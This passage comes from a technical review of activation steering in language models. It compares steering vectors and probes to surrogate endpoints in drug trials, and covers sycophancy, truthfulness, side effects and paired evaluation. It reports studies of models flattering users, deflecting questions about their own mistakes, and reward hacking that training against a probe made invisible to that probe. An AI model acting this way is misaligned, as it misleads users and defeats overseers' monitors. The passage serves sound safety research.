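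Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not represent Alice's opinion at all. They could instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the answer matches the one in her statement. A further experiment makes it less likely that word matching is the full explanation. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, where Alice had not yet given an answer, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong topic she would give. The other two unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

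Later work has reduced the problem without solving it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* sorts activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a feature like Alice's opinion should cancel out. This improved the probes, and the distraction also affected standard CCS less than the DeepMind experiments had suggested. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. In a test meant to show its limits, the method tried to find a preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than guessing, because that preference was not salient to the model.

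Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods included a probe trained with correct labels on the easier task of comparing numbers, so labels help most when they come from the task being tested.

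The same team used the methods to judge whether political statements were true. Nearly all the methods predicted a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Combining many probes helped with some distractions, but not reliably.

### The hope of a shared direction

If sycophancy can contaminate a truth direction, removing sycophancy might make a model more truthful. Nina Panickssery tested this idea in 2023, in an early experiment on steering against sycophancy. The experiment used opinion questions from Anthropic, many of them political. In each one, a fictional user gives a short biography and a view, then asks whether the model agrees with a related claim.

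Panickssery recorded activations in Llama 2 7B after an answer that matched the user's view and after one that didn't, then averaged the difference over 5,000 pairs to get a sycophancy vector. Adding the vector lowered the model's performance on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it raised it. With the vector added, the model answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and with it subtracted, that the mirror will break.

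None of the training questions had a factual answer, so the effect on factual questions was surprising. Panickssery suggested that a model might store one representation of the facts and another of how particular people's beliefs differ from them. A sycophancy vector would then move the model from the first toward the second on both political and factual questions.

However, TruthfulQA is a one-sided test of this idea. Its questions have popular wrong answers, so a vector that made the model reject popular claims, true or false, could also raise the score. To rule that out, a test must also include popular claims that are true.

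### Asking about both sides

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) ran such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of 25 topics, the user stated opposite positions in two separate conversations, giving 50 items. The topics ranged from matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, to settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth. Buchan prompted the model to talk like a friend, say whether it agreed, and explain why.

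Buchan computed the steering vector as the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed, using some of the topics and keeping the rest for testing. Three hypotheses predict different results when this vector is added:

- **It removes only sycophancy.** Agreement falls when the model is deferring to the user, and agreement with true statements stays the same.
- **It produces disagreement across the board.** Both kinds of agreement fall equally.
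- **It produces disagreement, but some answers resist.** Both kinds fall by different amounts.

Asking about both sides also shows which answers are sycophantic. The unsteered model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time that films are better than books, so its answers reflected a fairly stable preference rather than flattery. Buchan classed seven topics, including cats versus dogs, as sycophantic because the model agreed with each position more than 60% of the time.

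The results fit the third hypothesis. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with correct facts started at 96%, which matches the average for five of the six factual topics, and fell by 14%. The unsteered model accepted the sixth fact, that humans and dinosaurs lived at different times, only 55% of the time. Across all six topics, agreement with the correct statement fell by 20%. The steered model was less willing to accept that the Earth is round, that the Moon landing was real and that vaccines do not cause autism.

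This loss appears only when a user makes a true claim, so a test that checks only whether the model agrees with false claims would have missed it. The unsteered model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat, so steering had almost no agreement to remove. The vector would have seemed to remove nearly all the flattery without affecting factual answers.

The prompt mattered as well. Buchan repeated the test at half the strength on three topics of taste and three of fact, with the original prompt and two others:

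| Prompt | Agreement on matters of taste | Agreement with correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral question | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert giving an honest assessment | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

With the neutral prompt, the model was hardly sycophantic even without the vector, yet the vector harmed its factual answers more than with any other prompt. Likewise, a drug's side effects are hardest to justify in people who don't have the disease. Each figure for factual answers comes from only about 30 replies, but a drop of 30 points is too large to be chance.

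Buchan tested steering properly on only one small model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the vector lowered sycophantic agreement from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison with facts. In Llama, a random vector produced a 7-point gap between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 points for the steering vector, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the pattern.

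### Readable, but not separately steerable

The model's activations did differ between agreement on sycophantic topics and agreement with correct facts. For each kind of agreement, Buchan found the ten directions along which activations varied most. The overlap between the two sets of directions was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means they are perpendicular and 1 means they span the same space. Random splits of the same activations had an average overlap of 0.32.

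But the sycophantic directions captured 31% of the steering vector's squared length, and the factual ones captured 33%. The vector was therefore no more aligned with sycophantic agreement than with factual agreement, even though the model stored the two differently.

Buchan suggests that sycophantic agreement may have fallen so much further because the difference between sycophantic and factual agreement develops as the model writes, or because individual attention heads carry a distinction that is diluted in the residual stream. A simpler possibility is that the model agreed more firmly with the facts. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 5 for every statement. An answer that starts at 93% has log-odds of about 2.6 and drops to 8%. One that starts at 99.85% has log-odds of 6.5 and drops only to 82%. In 20 trials, both would look like near-total agreement before steering. Buchan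 similarly suggests that the model's agreement on the sycophantic topics may be shallow, but didn't measure the log-odds.

If that explanation is right, the vector leaves a fact unaffected only when the model's confidence in it is very high. The true statements most at risk would be the less familiar ones, where a user's correct view could be most useful.

### Including correct users when finding the vector

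Buchan's vector contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so it isn't surprising that it affected both kinds of agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one, and computed a mean difference for each.

Two coordinates, one for agreement and one for truth, show why this could help:

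| Reply | Agreement | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | +1 | +1 |
| Sycophantic agreement | +1 | −1 |
| Correct disagreement | −1 | +1 |
| Incorrect disagreement | −1 | −1 |

With equal numbers of each kind of reply, the average for agreement minus the average for disagreement is (2, 0), which has no truth component. Sycophantic agreement minus the average of the other three kinds is (4/3, −4/3). This vector is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction that the same subtraction gives for genuine agreement.

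In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but this fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. On average across layers, steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and none of the other behaviours by more than 1.0. Half of the users in the data made true claims, so the team tested correct users directly.

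This is the best evidence that steering can separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, but in the main experiment, steering made the model more sycophantic. The experiment used only questions the model reliably answered correctly. Before steering, it almost never agreed with false claims on these questions, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. This reliability might also have protected genuine agreement from steering.

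On harder questions adapted from TruthfulQA, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered agreement with false claims from 49.8% to 45.3% of replies and agreement with true claims from 6.2% to 6.0%. Both the benefit and the side effect were small, but the unsteered model agreed with true claims so rarely that this test could hardly have shown a large loss.

### Steering attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the user said it didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure.

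Probes could detect sycophantic replies from Gemma's residual stream with 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. Steering there barely changed the rate of abandoned answers, which went from 40.7% to 41.2%. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked better. These heads attended strongly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology.

The challenge followed every first answer, including the wrong ones, so the data include users who were right to object. Genadi and colleagues didn't report how steering affected those users separately, but we can work it out from the accuracy of the first and second answers. In Gemma before steering, 52.4% of first answers were correct and the model kept 59.3% of them, which accounts for 31.1 of the 42.6 percentage points of correct second answers. The other 11.5 points must be corrections of wrong first answers, or 24% of the 47.6% that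 were wrong. The same calculation gives the rest of the bottom row:

| | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, steered | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 40.7% | 34.4% | 51.7% | 25.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 24% | 39% | 25% | 22% |

Steering didn't make either model much less likely to correct itself when the user was right to object. In Gemma it seems to have made corrections more common, although pushing the attention heads in a random direction also raised the correction rate, to about 31%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. With so few questions, Gemma's fall in abandoned answers could be due to chance, but Llama's fall of 27 points almost certainly isn't.

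These users only expressed doubt, so the test doesn't show whether a steered model would accept a correct answer from a user. Llama's gains were also smaller on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where steering cut abandoned answers from 63.9% to 58.8% and an instruction to stay truthful cut them to 58.3%.

The same experiments weaken the case for a shared direction. In Gemma, steering along the truth direction from Inference-Time Intervention made the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in to a challenge. Across attention heads, the probe weights for truth and for sycophancy had an average cosine of −0.22, so they were only weakly opposed. Panickssery's vector came from matching a user's opinions, and giving in to a challenge may depend on something else. Still, raising a model's accuracy and making it stand by its answers appear to be partly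 separate problems.

### Borrowing a sceptical character

Instead of finding a sycophancy vector, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reused vectors made for role play. Each was the difference between the model's activations when playing a character and its default activations. The team steered two models toward a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge, and compared the results with a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy. The table shows the fall, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the user's view:

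| Vector | Gemma 2 27B (59.7% before steering) | Qwen 3 32B (84% before steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Made for sycophancy | 8.9 | 20.9 |
| Skeptic | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | 8.7 | 16.6 |
| Judge | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Random, at the characters' strength | −3.0 (a rise) | 1.6 |

In Gemma, the characters did about as well as the specific vector. In Qwen, the skeptic and the devil's advocate came close, but the judge did not. The questions came from a survey of philosophers and most have no agreed answer, so the main test measures independence from the user rather than accuracy.

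The names of these vectors don't reliably describe what they do. The vectors for two more characters, a scientist and a contrarian, also reduced sycophancy, but in Qwen the strengths the team selected pushed the model away from those characters. The team therefore left both vectors out of its main comparison.

To test how steering affected replies to users who were right, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight plainly true claims, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and eight plainly false ones. They first reported 14 correct replies out of 16 with the judge vector, 13 with the skeptic vector, 12 without steering, and 9 with the specific sycophancy vector. This suggested that the judge and skeptic vectors preserved accuracy while the specific vector reduced it.

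The revised paper withdraws that comparison. The original keyword scoring had missed correct replies, including one that explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. When an AI reviewer reread the saved replies, the judge, the skeptic, the specific vector and the unsteered model each had 16 correct out of 16. The devil's advocate had 13, and its other three replies were too unclear to grade.

The skeptic and judge vectors preserved Qwen's accuracy when the user was right, but so did the method they were supposed to improve on. Eight easy claims are also too few to detect a moderate side effect. If steering made a model reject 14% of true claims, similar to the loss in Buchan's test, the model would still accept all eight about 30% of the time.

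### When the user supplies the right answer

The most harmful mistake may be to reject a correction from a user who knows something the model doesn't. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this with 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer but admitted to being unsure. With the paper's own method, which changes the model by training instead of steering, three models accepted only 65% to 80% of these suggestions, even though the method was among the best at balancing resistance to false claims with openness to true ones. Simply training a model to distrust users made it more likely to reject true information.

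Steering may involve a similar trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for reducing sycophancy can make a model less likely to change its answer when a user offers genuine evidence. Its main steering results use the best settings found for each model, so a typical setting would probably do worse. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) extends Buchan's finding to cases where a model should correct itself after a challenge, and finds that the size of the effect depends on how long the model's reply is allowed to be. A test that allows only a one-word answer could therefore be misleading about a chatbot that can reason before it replies.

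## What else changes when a model is steered, and does pushing harder help?

A steering vector meant to remove flattery can also make a model less willing to agree that the Earth is round. Researchers can easily miss such side effects because they usually test fluency or exam scores rather than behaviour close to the target. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé (2026) reviewed in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, eight included a test of fluency or general ability, but only two included a test of closely related behaviour.

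An intervention is specific if it changes only what it is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity.** Unrelated abilities, such as fluency and school maths, stay the same.
- **Control specificity.** Behaviour closely related to the target stays the same. A model steered to stop flattering users should still agree with true statements.
- **Robust specificity.** That related behaviour also stays the same when conditions change, for example when the prompt contains misleading material. None of the 12 earlier works tested this.

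### Following the supplied text

Many products have a model answer questions from supplied documents. Goyal and Daumé steered four models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to follow a supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in training. One question was who won the 1994 US college basketball championship. The model may have learned that the Arkansas Razorbacks won, but the text names the Duke Blue Devils, so the steered model should answer Duke. Arkansas did win, so this experiment rewards faithfulness to the text even when the text is false.

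To test control specificity, they asked the same kind of question without any accompanying text, so the model should answer from memory. To test robust specificity, they added a distractor, such as a sentence saying that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996. That sentence doesn't answer the question, so the model should still say Arkansas.

They compared five methods, including the mean difference and the weights of a linear probe. The training examples included questions without any text, paired with the remembered answer, to protect the model's use of its memory. These are the results for the mean difference, as accuracy before and after steering:

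| Model | Text contradicts memory | No text | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

The other methods had similar effects. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, accuracy with a distractor fell by 10 to 25 percentage points, while accuracy without any text changed by at most 7. General abilities mostly held up too, although one method cut Llama 8B's score on the MMLU exam questions by 27 points.

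The steered models could still give the correct answers when there was no text, so the vectors seem to have made them rely on whatever text was present, relevant or not. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have seen a large benefit and almost no harm. But document searches often return passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer, so the third test may be the closest to ordinary use.

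Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they were more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

### Side effects across many behaviours

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects more widely. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less social bias, one purpose at a time, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. The datasets cover harmful requests, bias, hallucination, reasoning, factual misconceptions, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy, favouring a brand and trying to keep the user talking. Three of the five steering methods use mean differences, and two use the directions along which activations vary most.

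The team summarised the side effects in one number, called entanglement:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

The sum runs over the n datasets that don't measure the target. If there are ten, and steering lowers the score on one by 30 points without changing the others, the entanglement is √(900/10), or about 9.5. A moderate value can therefore hide a large drop on one dataset. An improvement of 30 points would give the same value.

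Steering changed social behaviours and moral and political judgement most, whatever it targeted. The worst deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%. Models became consistently more sycophantic when steered to answer harmful requests. Reasoning scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed nearly all of these effects.

Two methods of steering Llama against hallucination improved its accuracy on questions drawn from Wikipedia by 50%. One also made the model contradict supplied text less often, but the other made it do so more often. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

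Siu and colleagues divided each method's effect on its target by its entanglement. For hallucination, this ratio was above 1 in only two of 15 combinations of method and model. In Gemma, the ratio was negative for four of the five methods. Entanglement can't be negative, so those methods must have made hallucination worse overall. Some individual figures are noisy because the sycophancy test had only 110 prompts and the team cut replies off at 64 tokens.

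In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each model along about 50 mean-difference vectors, and another model graded every reply on all 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4. On average, each vector detectably changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

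About 64% of the variation in these changes lay along a single axis, from long, elaborate replies to short ones. The effects were often asymmetric. In the smallest model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

This asymmetry undermines the common safety check of whether a steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for behaviours that should not change. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one we steer along, so it can't predict effects that depend on which one we choose. Measures of this kind accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

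Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a push would travel through the later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. Among the largest effects they predicted, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions are accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test, but not to replace the tests. The grades may also be unreliable, because human raters reproduced the grading model's ordering for only four of 15 behaviours.

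### Strength as a dose

The ACCORD and CHOIR trials showed that pushing a biomarker further can harm patients. Steering a model more strongly can also make its answers worse, for example by making them less informative.

TruthfulQA counts empty answers as truthful but not as informative, so a model can raise its truthfulness score by replacing wrong answers with empty ones. Its score can also rise if it corrects a few errors while replacing right answers with empty ones.

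*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of steering in Llama 2 7B and the number of attention heads steered. As either increased, truthfulness rose and informativeness fell. The product of the two scores was highest at a moderate setting, with 18 heads and a strength of 60, and fell beyond that.

They also compared several existing methods. The last column below is our own calculation of the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, assuming that every uninformative answer was truthful:

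| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.3% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 94.5% | 80.6% | 75.0% |
| Mean difference, added to the residual stream | 71.6% | 83.8% | 55.4% |

Inference-Time Intervention raised truthfulness by 27.7 percentage points, of which 19.0 came from additional uninformative answers and 8.7 from additional answers that were both true and informative. Steering with the mean difference vector raised truthfulness by 4.8 points but lowered the share of true, informative answers by 10.9. A developer who looked only at the truthfulness score would have adopted this vector even though it made the model worse.

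Saying less is an improvement when the model would otherwise have been wrong, but the truthfulness score doesn't show whether an empty answer replaced an error or a correct answer. On PopQA, pushing the model strongly toward "unknown" replaced many of both.

Stronger steering also increases other side effects. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering that changed the model's word probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. When they dropped this limit, steering worked at least as well for harmfulness and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes a method that often scored highly on truthfulness while greatly reducing exam accuracy and fluency. Leaving the first and last layers unsteered reduced both the intended effect and the damage.

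Ong and colleagues found that side effects grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the push, across the range where the text stayed readable. They found little sign that a weak enough push would have no side effects. A gentler push therefore reduces side effects without removing them, and it usually reduces the benefit as well.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even when steering works on average, it can also have the opposite of its intended effect on individual prompts. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that this happens often. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. Steering along the mean difference made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of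 the inputs. That share ranged from 3% in some sets to 50% in others.

This happens partly because a mean difference averages over examples that may disagree. Suppose we subtract the activation for the unwanted answer from the activation for the wanted one in three examples, and get (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). The average is (1, 0), which points roughly the same way as the first two differences but opposite to the third. Adding it to the third example therefore moves the activation toward the unwanted answer.

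Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better, and backfired less often, in datasets where the differences between activations for wanted and unwanted answers pointed in similar directions across examples. It also worked better where those activations overlapped less along the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the vector stabilizes after fewer examples in the more steerable datasets. Researchers can check all three properties before steering.

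Changing the prompt format helped less. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training examples, and some of the resulting vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.07. Yet no format clearly worked better than the others, so how reliably steering works seems to depend mainly on the behaviour being steered. They tested only one model, and only on multiple-choice questions.

These reversals clearly show a surrogate failing for individual inputs, since the probe score rises just as much for those whose answers get worse. Unlike doctors in a drug trial, a researcher can identify every harmed case by running each prompt with and without steering.

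### Steering only when a detector fires

Most of the methods above steer every answer, including those that were already correct. Conditional steering acts only when a detector finds a problem, which should limit the damage. Cheng and colleagues built a version for truthfulness:

1. After each token, average the verdicts of truth probes on 24 attention heads.
2. If the estimated chance that the answer is going wrong exceeds a threshold, delete the last ten tokens.
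3. Write them again with steering, pushing harder when the estimated chance is higher.

The product of truthfulness and informativeness shows how much the timing matters:

| When the model is steered | Product |
|---|---|
| Never | 66.5% |
| Always | 76.1% |
| When the probes flag the question | 72.6% |
| When they flag the answer, without deleting anything | 62.1% |
| When they flag the answer, after deleting ten tokens | 80.6% |

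Steering only the flagged answers worked better than steering all of them, but only when the model could go back and rewrite. Otherwise, the model had already written the false claim by the time steering began, and the result was worse than no steering. Flagging from the question alone also did poorly, presumably because the same question can lead to a right or a wrong answer. The version in the last row still reduced the model's informativeness, to 85.8%. Another version, which used mean differences for both detection and steering, scored 95.0% on informativeness and 88.4% on truthfulness, for a product of 83.9%.

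Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, applied the idea to honesty, token by token. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a prompt describing a mistake it had made and telling it to deflect questions about it. Their detector is a linear probe with a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. A token with a probe score ρ below m gets a push along the probe direction v (scaled to length 1), by one of two rules:

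- **Fixed target.** h′ = h + (s − ρ)·v, which moves the score to a set value s.
- **Reflection.** h′ = h + 2a(m − ρ)·v, which at a = 1 moves the score as far above the boundary as it was below.

Suppose m = 0, s = 6 and a = 1. A clearly dishonest token with a score of −4 moves by 10 under the first rule and 8 under the second. A borderline token at −0.5 moves by 6.5 under the first rule but only 1 under the second.

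| Steering in Llama | Honesty (0 to 100) | Effect on general abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | |
| Every token, by the same amount | 75 | Worse on all three benchmarks |
| Fixed target | 77 | Worse |
| Reflection | 62 | Best preserved |

Without steering, the model scored 93 when prompted to be honest. The fixed-target rule preserved general abilities in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, but not in Llama, where activations for ordinary exam questions fell near or below the boundary. The detector therefore fired on neutral text, and the rule moved its activations all the way to the target. Llama's best target was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies, so a false alarm was damaging. Reflection does less damage when the detector misjudges borderline text, but it restored less honesty.

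Herbster and colleagues also tested five-turn conversations. All three methods kept the model honest and coherent, but steering every token caused the most repetition and reflection caused the least. These tests measure whether a model discloses what it has been told, so they don't show that conditional steering would correct a misconception.

The wider tests by Siu and colleagues partly support conditional steering. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than their standard method, but with slightly more entanglement. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the detector's threshold. In one case, steering Llama to stop contradicting supplied text made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the steering was supposed to switch on only for relevant prompts.

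Conditional steering can only be as selective as its detector. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, so most of the steered answers were already correct. This is still much better than steering all 900 correct answers. But the 20 errors the detector misses are likely to include those that come from strong, familiar associations, because truth probes don't reliably distinguish these from correct answers.

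## How could a steering method be tested as a drug is?

Before a new drug goes on sale, its maker has to compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. A developer could similarly compare a model's behavior with and without a steering vector. Each criterion that statisticians developed for biomarkers could then be checked with an experiment on the steered model.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

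In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the lowest level, a researcher observes a correlation, such as a probe's score predicting which answers are true. At the middle level, the researcher changes the activations and measures the average effect on the answers. Claims at the highest level concern a single case, such as whether steering would have corrected a particular answer. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one, but they argue that researchers often write as if it did. For example, a probe's high AUROC doesn't show that steering will make the answers truer.

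They recommend stating the exact quantity of interest before choosing a method. For truth steering, that might be the change in the share of correct and useful answers for a specified set of prompts, vector, layer and strength. In the table below, we translate the medical criteria into measurements of this kind.

| Question from medicine | What to measure on a steered model | What counts as failure | A result that bears on it |
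|---|---|---|---|
| Does the surrogate predict the outcome in individuals? | The probe's AUROC on answers the model wrote, separately for each kind of error | Close to 0.5 for any common kind of error | Cheang and colleagues: 0.69 for errors that come from familiar associations |
| Is that link free of confounding? | The AUROC when true and false answers follow the same prompt | A sharp fall | von Klinski and colleagues: one probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201 |
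| Does the treatment change the outcome? | Accuracy with the vector and with a random vector that has equal side effects | The random vector does as well | Sadeghi and Becker: the "unknown" vector corrected about 10 of 139 errors, and random pushes about 9 |
| Does the whole effect run through the surrogate? | Accuracy of steered and unsteered answers with the same probe score | Steered answers are less accurate at the same score | Kumaran and colleagues: 39% of a confidence vector's effect bypassed the steps they measured |
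| Does the treatment do harm by another route? | Agreement with true claims, related behaviours, general ability | A loss above a limit set in advance | Buchan: agreement with correct facts fell by 20% |
| Does it harm some patients? | Every prompt with and without steering | Too many correct answers become wrong | Braun and colleagues: the intended answer became less likely for about a third of inputs |
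| Does the result hold for new patients? | The same test on new subjects and in long conversations | The effect disappears or reverses | Lampinen and colleagues: one push had opposite effects before and after a conversation |
| Across treatments, do effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome? | Both effects, for many vectors | A weak association after correcting for noise | Cheng and colleagues: one vector raised truthfulness by 4.8 points and lowered true, informative answers by 10.9 |

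The evidence on two of these criteria is limited. Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence rather than truth, and one vector from Cheng and colleagues isn't enough to establish a pattern across many vectors.

### Why the probe cannot be its own judge

Steering raises its own probe's score automatically, so a developer should instead run the probe on an unsteered copy of the model as it reads the finished answers. Choosing a vector by this score can still exaggerate its benefit. Suppose a developer tries 50 vectors and keeps the one whose answers score highest. If the vectors' real gains and the probe's errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical vector is error.

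A 2026 conference talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argues that the correlation between a surrogate and its target is the wrong thing to check here. Its model is the Watt governor, a device that keeps adjusting a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Optimising a surrogate is useful only while each improvement in the surrogate brings a matching improvement in the target. An invented example shows how this differs from correlation:

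| Steering strength | Rise in probe score | Correct answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 3 | 640 |
| 2 | 6 | 645 |
| 3 | 9 | 615 |

Across the four settings, probe score and accuracy have a correlation of 0.30, and even the strongest setting produces more correct answers than no steering. But the first and last increases in steering strength raised the probe score equally, although the first added 40 correct answers and the last lost 30. The developer would find this out only by counting correct answers after each increase.

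Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised models during training when a probe detected something unwanted, such as reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). Training can lower this penalty by changing what the model writes, or by changing how it represents the same text so that the probe no longer detects the problem. When the team let the training signal pass through the probe's score, which allows the second kind of change, the original probe became much worse at detecting reward hacking, even though the training had suppressed the behaviour. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect it again, so the model still held the information but represented it differently.

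In most of the settings tested, a refitted linear probe was enough. In some vision experiments, however, removing a concept's direction left information that only a nonlinear probe could recover. A low reading from one probe, like a high one, therefore doesn't settle whether the concept is present.

Steering also directly changes how a model represents a given text. A developer could refit the probe on steered activations to check whether truth can still be read from them. This requires new answers labelled true or false, and a developer with those labels can simply count the true ones.

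### The same prompt, with and without steering

Unlike the doctors in a drug trial, a developer can see both outcomes for every case. Suppose steering raises accuracy on 1,000 prompts from 60% to 64%:

| | Correct with steering | Wrong with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without steering | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Wrong without steering | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Steering fixed 90 answers and broke 50. A trial with separate groups would show only the two accuracy rates, 60% and 64%, which are consistent with any number of broken answers from 0 to 360. That number matters because the vector could do more harm than good. With 90 answers fixed and 50 broken, it does net harm if breaking a correct answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. The developer can also read the 50 broken answers and look for a common feature, such as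 the user having stated a correct but unfamiliar fact.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the 4-point gain is about 1.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 6.3. With two separate groups of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the interval would include zero.

We can also test whether steering changes answers in ways the probe misses. This is the idea behind causal necessity, the requirement that a treatment affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changes. At the steered layer, the probe's score rises for every prompt, so nobody's "surrogate" stays the same. But an unsteered copy of the model can read both finished answers. The 140 changed answers might then divide like this:

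| Probe score of the finished answer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 75 | 15 |
| Barely changed | 10 | 10 |
| Fell | 5 | 25 |

Here the probe detects most of what steering does. If the scores of 30 of the 50 broken answers had barely changed, most of the harm would come by a route the probe doesn't measure.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run of the unsteered model might also correct 45 wrong answers and get 45 right ones wrong. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, or run each prompt many times with and without steering and compare how often the answers are correct. A paired run is valid only for a single reply, because a user's next message depends on the reply the user has just read. To test whole conversations, the developer has to assign users at random to a steered or an unsteered model, as in an ordinary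 trial. The 1,000 prompts also need to resemble the ones that users send because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, learning what an intervention did to one input doesn't tell us what it will do to others.

### When can a cheap test replace a trial?

Companies that build products on language models face a similar choice many times a month. They can check a change, such as a new prompt, with an automated test called an eval, which often uses another language model as the judge, or they can run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version, and wait for the results. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, uses the statistics of surrogate endpoints to work out when the eval is enough, treating each product change as one trial. The eval can replace the A/B test only if, across many past changes of the same kind, a change's effect on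 the eval has predicted its effect on users.

Agreement between the eval and human judges on individual answers doesn't establish this. Nor does Prentice's condition, which requires the treatment's effect on the outcome to run entirely through the surrogate. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level validity are independent, with an example of each occurring without the other. In this one, every change affects users only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds:

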